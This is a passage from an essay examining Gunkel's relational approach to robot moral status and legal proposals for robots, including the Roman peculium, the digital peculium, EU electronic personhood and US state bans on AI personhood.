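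Gunkel presents the relational turn as a description of how moral judgement comes about, and a description cannot be relativist. Shimizu, who discussed the book with Gunkel almost daily in early 2025, doubts that Gunkel can stop at description, because "moral status" normally implies a demand on everyone. To avoid relativism, Shimizu suggests that a relationship creates a special duty that binds only the person in it. If I have grown close to a robot, I may owe it some consideration that you don't.

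Gunkel's relational approach seems right about many attachments, but he has no clear account of whether relationships or properties should prevail when they conflict. In Shimizu's example, someone would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger, while believing that only the stranger can suffer. If the properties should prevail, as most people would surely say, the relational approach describes our attachments but leaves the distinction between persons and things in place.

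### Human-centred relations and hidden properties

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that the relational approach fails by its own standards. Gunkel had criticised Darling's proposal as human-centred because it depends on how "we" see things. Sætra replies that the relational approach is human-centred too, because a robot gains standing from how humans perceive and treat it, and what happens inside the robot seems not to matter. He contrasts this with relational theories of animal ethics, which require a relationship to go both ways.

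Gunkel answers that ethics and law are human business, so any ethics has to start from a human point of view. He also says that the label doesn't fit his position, because he wants to dismantle the opposition between human-centred and other ethics. His first point is reasonable, and Sætra himself says that human-centred ethics is not necessarily bad. But Darling could defend herself with the same point, so Gunkel has to drop his objection to her or find a different one.

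Sætra's other main objection is that the relational approach still depends on properties, because people form relationships with robots that talk, move or look a certain way. His example is Paro, a robotic seal. Someone who becomes attached to one Paro may have duties to that one and no others. But if all Paros deserve consideration because people could become attached to them, their standing depends on a property they share. The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a milder version of the point. He grants that we don't usually list someone's properties before deciding how to treat them, but thinks mental properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate. Abootaleb Safdari, who is sympathetic to the relational approach, calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks returning to the view it opposes.

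Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties. In their view, we respond to others first and then find the properties that justify our response. They reverse Sætra's charge, saying that the properties approach is relationalism in disguise. People may often make up their minds first and look for reasons afterwards, but those reasons can still be good or bad. Someone who treats a robot as conscious may later learn that it was playing recordings, and would then have grounds to reconsider. It's unclear how this discovery could count against the relationship if properties were only a product of it.

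Gunkel also says little about what a relation is. A defender of the old division could accept that relations come first but argue that using something as a tool is also a relation. The relational approach would then reproduce the division between persons and things. Gunkel gives the approach only one chapter out of seven, which leaves little space to answer this objection. He calls the book the start of a journey rather than its destination, and it makes a much fuller case against the existing categories than for any replacement.

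### What the deadlock shows

Gunkel's argument therefore depends heavily on the deadlock, but the three problems behind it do not all show that the categories are faulty. Detecting consciousness is a problem of evidence, and a reliable test would settle many disputes about robots without changing the idea of a person. Müller compares this problem to the question of whether fish feel pain. Researchers approach that question by clarifying the concept of pain, building theories and studying the behaviour and inner structure of fish, and their slow progress is no reason to give up the concept.

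Determination is different, because we can't settle by experiment whether self-awareness or the capacity to suffer matters more. This is a moral disagreement, and it would remain even if people stopped talking about persons and things, because they would still have to work out which beings they can wrong.

Gunkel's proposal also faces the problem of who decides. Sætra mentions the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, and a child's security blanket. Somebody has to decide whether these relationships confer moral standing, and the relational approach doesn't specify who. If power distorts judgements about consciousness, it can distort relationships too, since manufacturers can design commercial robots to encourage attachment. *Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally* warns that talk of robot rights will shield the industry from legal accountability.

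A case that stayed unclassifiable after all the facts were known would be better evidence against the division. A much-loved robot that feels nothing is probably not such a case. Müller says it can have "derived moral status", like a teddy bear or a religious symbol. On this view, damaging it is wrong because of what it means to someone, and the duty not to damage it is owed to that person. The robot is still a thing, but people may not treat it however they like.

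Müller notes in passing that many AI systems have no particular body and no other identity that could make them the bearer of moral status, and he concludes that the question of their status may not even arise. But if such a system did show signs of consciousness, we would have to ask whether the possible person was the program, one running copy of it or something else, and a test for consciousness might not settle that. We can't classify something as a person or a thing unless we already know which individual we are classifying. Gunkel's case would be stronger if it relied more on this difficulty and less on disagreement among philosophers.

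## Does the law need a category between person and thing for robots?

Courts have to decide who pays when a machine makes a bad contract or injures someone, even if philosophers disagree about what the machine is. Some lawyers have looked for a model in the Roman slave, who counted as both a person and a thing. Others would make robots legal persons by statute, and still others would keep them as things and change the liability rules.

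### The slave's fund

Under the older Roman civil law, a slave's promise did not bind his master, and nobody could sue the slave, so a trader who lent money to a slave had no claim that a court would enforce. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, dealt with this by creating several actions against the master. One allowed the slave's creditors to sue the master up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund that the master owned but let the slave manage.

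Gaius explains the calculation in book 4 of the *Institutes*. Suppose the fund holds 100, and the slave owes 20 to his master and 150 to a trader. The master deducts his own 20 first, and only what remains counts as peculium. The trader can recover at most 80 of the 150 and can't claim the rest from the master's other property.

The master had this protection only if he had stayed out of the business and gained nothing from it. If he knew that the slave was trading with the fund, he lost his priority and shared the trading capital with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. With the whole 100 invested in the business, the trader would get about 88 and the master about 12. If the master had not known, but the slave had spent 50 of the loan on repairing the master's house, the master owed that 50 in full and the remaining 100 only up to the limit of the fund, so the trader could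 recover 130. A master owed all 150 if he had told the slave to take the loan, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the debt arose from that business.

A different rule covered theft and injury by a slave. The victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave (noxal surrender). Gaius's reason is that a slave's wrongdoing should not cost the master more than the slave himself. If a slave worth 100 did damage worth 300, the master could settle by giving him up. Liability also followed the slave, so a buyer became liable for the slave's earlier wrongs, and a freed slave became liable for his own. No action arose if the slave had wronged his own master, because courts would not enforce any obligation between them.

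### A fund for software

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, adapted the peculium to computer programs in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. He thinks holding the owner liable works well enough for a program that does one job within fixed limits. It is harder to assign liability when programs bargain with each other and a fault makes one of them pay far too much. The sellers may want to hold the owner to the inflated price, and the owner may reply that the sellers should have noticed something was wrong. Traders can settle such disputes in advance by signing a common set of rules, but then only signatories can trade.

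Katz proposes a public register instead. An owner who registers a program and sets aside a fund for it would be liable only up to the value of the fund, while an owner who doesn't register would be strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. The register would show who owns the program, how large the fund is and how much is already committed to earlier deals. If a fund of 100 has 60 committed, the next trader knows that 40 is available. An insurer or bank would guarantee the money. Katz compares the scheme to car registration. The scheme would also address two weaknesses he sees in the Roman system, where it is unclear how a trader could find out the size of the fund or what stopped the master from emptying it.

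This limit on liability is easier to defend for contracts than for accidents. A trader can consult the register and refuse the deal, but a pedestrian cannot check a robot's fund before being hit. Katz would make exceptions for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure people. He mentions noxal surrender only in a note, where he wonders whether someone harmed by a robot might become its owner. He calls the Roman rule a blunt instrument because a slave's value was unrelated to the harm done. The rule would suit software even less, since an owner could hand over one copy and keep another.

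The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls a fund of this kind a "digital peculium". In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), he recommends it for robo-traders, programs that buy and sell for their owners. Such a program could ruin its owner, and strict liability deals with that risk mainly by making people use the technology less. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) separates whether a robot can act with legal effect in business from whether it is a legal person, two questions he thinks lawmakers and scholars often confuse. A robot could have legal effect in business without being a legal person, and he compares this to the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without its own legal personality. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, takes up the digital peculium because it seems premature to make robots persons.

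Pagallo has also been wary of the Roman comparison, writing in an early conference abstract that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts usually suggested, and that thinking of robots as slaves encourages a human-centred view of them.

Deibel takes less from Rome than the title *Back to (for) the Future* suggests. She accepts the idea of limited liability and suggests compulsory insurance, backed by a compensation fund, as the modern successor to the peculium and noxal surrender. She also imagines an AI system in the far future might resemble a Roman freedman, who had legal capacity but still owed services to his former master. But she does not offer the Roman remedies as solutions, and says that studying them gives no reason to adopt "a slavery narrative". For accidents, she leans towards strict liability for manufacturers, who are usually best placed to prevent the harm.

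Deibel expects AI systems to be persons and things at once, as slaves were, but her proposals do not depend on this double status. Drivers can insure their cars without the law treating a car as partly a person. In every version of the digital peculium, the money comes from the owner or an insurer, so the machine can remain a thing. The slave's double status mattered in Rome because he was a human being who could understand a promise. Lawmakers have found a simpler solution for software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law that Chesterman (2026) cites in *From Slaves to Synths?*, contracts made by electronic agents are valid although the agents are not persons.

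### Gunkel on robots as slaves

Bryson defended the comparison with slaves most bluntly, in her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that people should not treat robots as persons or hold them responsible for their actions, because people design, build and own robots and choose their goals. By "slave" she meant a servant to whom nobody owes anything. In her view, people who treat a robot as a companion waste care they could give to other people.

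Gunkel devotes a chapter of *Person, Thing, Robot* to such proposals, which he calls "Slavery 2.0". He sees their appeal, because the slave was a way around the strict choice between person and thing, but thinks they cause more problems than they solve. He objects that punishing a robot makes little sense, that the model revives the relation between master and slave, and that it imposes one culture's law on everyone else.

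The objection about punishment works against putting robots on trial, but not against the digital peculium, which compensates creditors without punishing anyone. But it does point to a difference between slaves and software. Slaves often used their peculium to buy their freedom, so they had a reason to look after it, whereas Katz admits he can't see how to give a program a similar incentive. The program's owner therefore has to take all the precautions, and limited liability gives the owner less reason to take them.

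How much the revival of mastery matters depends on what robots are like. If a robot has no interests, owning it does not wrong it, just as owning a plough does not wrong the plough, and lawyers could avoid much of the offence by talking about insurance instead of slaves. Chesterman is also uneasy about the comparison with slaves, but for the opposite reason to Gunkel. He fears that likening machines to oppressed people trivialises what those people achieved. If some robots could suffer, Gunkel's objection would be much stronger, because their owners would be masters in the full sense and even a well-designed fund would do nothing for the robots.

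Anyone who presents Roman law as the natural answer for the whole world can fairly be accused of cultural imposition. The charge is weaker against one country's decision to limit liability, because the country can judge the rule by its results, wherever the idea came from.

### Electronic persons and robot pedestrians

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several legal solutions for robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The clause concerned liability and did not mention robot rights. Pagallo complains that it left unclear whether the Parliament meant full legal personhood or only accountability in business.

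Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the proposal. *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), an essay against legal personhood for AI, reports that they objected on technical, ethical and legal grounds and called personhood for robots inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". Later EU proposals dropped the idea.

Chesterman explains the main practical objection with the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be useless to the victim if the car owned nothing. A legislature could require the car to have a fund, but the victim could claim from the same fund if the car were a thing and its owner or insurer were the defendant, so personhood would add little. Personhood might help if nobody could identify an owner, but Chesterman suggests that even then lawmakers could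 set up a company around the system under existing company law.

Some of the best-known examples of robots being treated as persons are even less substantial. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Chesterman calls the announcement a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. Pagallo sees more sense in the case of Alicia T., an AI system that the Finnish company Tieto appointed to a management team in 2016, reportedly with the power to vote. A company can count a program's output as a vote without making the program a citizen or a legal person.

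In Gunkel's example, Pennsylvania labels delivery robots "pedestrians", but the label doesn't make them legal persons either. It gives them no power to own property, make a contract or sue. If a town wrongly banned the robots from its pavements, the company that operates them would complain, so the freedom to use the pavement is better understood as the company's.

Lawyers have long used this kind of convenient label. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) discusses an 1828 American case, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The case name lists the casks as if they were the defendant, but the court gave them no legal standing. Naming them allowed the court to decide who should have the wine even if the owner was absent or unknown. Calling Pennsylvania's robots pedestrians is a similar device.

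### The case for keeping robots as things

Bryson developed her position with two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in a 2017 article on what they call synthetic persons. Pagallo quotes their warning about two kinds of abuse. People could use robots that are legal persons to shield themselves from liability, and robots could violate human rights without anyone being able to hold the robots to account. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think these dangers outweigh any moral interests that personhood for AI might protect.

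Pagallo replies that Bryson and her colleagues also confuse personhood with accountability in business. He is right that an argument against making robots persons isn't automatically an argument against registers, insurance or special funds. But the first kind of abuse doesn't require personhood. An owner who is liable only for a fund of 100 is protected from larger claims whether or not the robot is a person, as the example of the Roman trader who lost 70 shows. Bryson and her colleagues therefore give us a reason to examine closely any limit on liability, including the digital peculium.

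*Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally*, by Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale, compares robot rights to the rights of corporations rather than to human rights. They argue that corporate rights have mostly strengthened business in ways that harm workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights would do the same. Chesterman makes the narrower point that a company consists of people, so a court can usually trace its decisions to them, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand why it acted as it did. He would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems closely and have enough money available to pay for harm.

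*Tool or Colleague?* contrasts recent arguments for AI personhood with Christopher Stone's 1972 argument that trees and rivers should have legal standing. Stone treated standing as something people create for their own purposes, in this case to protect the environment. Supporters of AI personhood often start instead from how people already deal with machines. Many of them rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that you can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win. The essay objects that, in these arguments, a useful way of predicting a machine gradually becomes a claim that the machine has intentions, and then a claim that the law must respect them.

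This is a good objection to a common shortcut. It may also apply to the relational approach, which likewise begins with how people respond to machines. The essay is less convincing when it relies on the daily failures of Siri and ChatGPT, because engineers can correct failures, and a machine that never made mistakes might still have no interests to protect. The essay also quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who said that nobody can treat the same thing as both a tool and a colleague. Roman masters came close to doing so when they left a slave to run a business while keeping the power to sell him. This arrangement worked well for the masters, so the problem with combining the two roles is moral rather than practical.

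### Legal identity, and laws against it

Alexander and her co-authors accept that AI systems are currently objects wherever the law has settled the matter, but doubt that all of them can remain so. When an object causes harm, lawyers normally trace it to a person, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty product. This becomes harder as machines act less predictably and with less supervision. Alexander and her co-authors also expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which anyone can do with an object. They fear that judges will respond with strained and conflicting decisions, until the law as a whole no longer makes sense.

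Their alternative relies on the distinction between natural and fictional persons, not on a category between person and thing. The law only recognises natural persons, but it creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. They argue that even where a river is said to have legal personality, the person is really an organisation that acts for the river. They use the United Nations term "legal identity" for recognition as a natural person, which usually begins when officials register a birth. This recognition brings rights to life and due process, and freedom from slavery. They consider extending it to AI systems that are advanced enough and distinct enough from one another to count as individuals.

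The digital peculium presupposes an owner, but if a system had legal identity and the freedom from slavery that goes with it, presumably no company could own it, sell it or delete it at will. Legal identity is therefore a far more demanding proposal than electronic personhood, and it would be hard to justify without evidence that the system has interests of its own. The examples of marriage and inheritance don't supply this evidence. A court can refuse to let someone marry a robot without contradicting itself, just as it can refuse to let someone marry a dog.

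Some American legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, plants and bodies of water, among other things. The lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about rights for nature as about robots. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 concentrated on AI, and would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

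A general ban on personhood rules out less than it seems to. It wouldn't stop Idaho from requiring an insured fund for trading software, because the software would still be a thing. It also might not stop someone from setting up a company and letting a program make its decisions, because the company would be the legal person. *Tool or Colleague?* notes that some scholars consider American business law flexible enough to give programs a legal status in this way. The Ohio bill is meant to close that gap by listing specifically what an AI system may not do.

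### One capacity at a time

The Ohio bill's method fits the answer many lawyers would give to Gunkel. If legal personhood is a bundle of capacities, as Kelsen thought, a legislature can grant or refuse each one separately. Companies already have different bundles in different places. Pagallo points out that most European companies, unlike American ones, have no political rights such as freedom of speech. A legislature could let a program conclude contracts without letting it own property, and could protect a robot from vandalism without letting it sue. None of this requires a third category, because "person" and "thing" no longer settle every question about what the law allows.

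Gunkel accepts part of this answer. In a 2022 Sentience Institute interview, *David Gunkel on robot rights*, he said that robot rights would not be the same as human rights, and that robots might have their own set of "powers, claims, privileges, or immunities". This is close to what the lawyers propose. But in *Person, Thing, Robot*, he wants to rebuild the whole system of categories rather than add to it. He replies that each of these choices still ranks persons over things, because persons decide which capacities a thing will have, usually for their own benefit.

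This description is accurate, but it isn't always a criticism. If a delivery robot has no interests, people don't wrong it by giving it only the legal capacities that suit them. Legislators likewise rank human purposes above those of companies, and few people think companies deserve better.

The reply has more force for a being that can be wronged. A Roman slave could manage a fund, run a shop and bind his master by a contract, yet his master could still hand him over to compensate someone else for a loss. The jurists had given him these capacities one at a time, and nearly all of them served his master or his master's creditors. A legislature that gave robots capacities in the same way could easily repeat the mistake if robots turned out to have interests of their own. A new category between person and thing would not prevent this, since the slave was already classed as both. Such a robot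 would need some protections that its owner could not waive. Lawmakers could provide them by recognising the robot as a person or by limiting what owners may do to it, as they do for animals.
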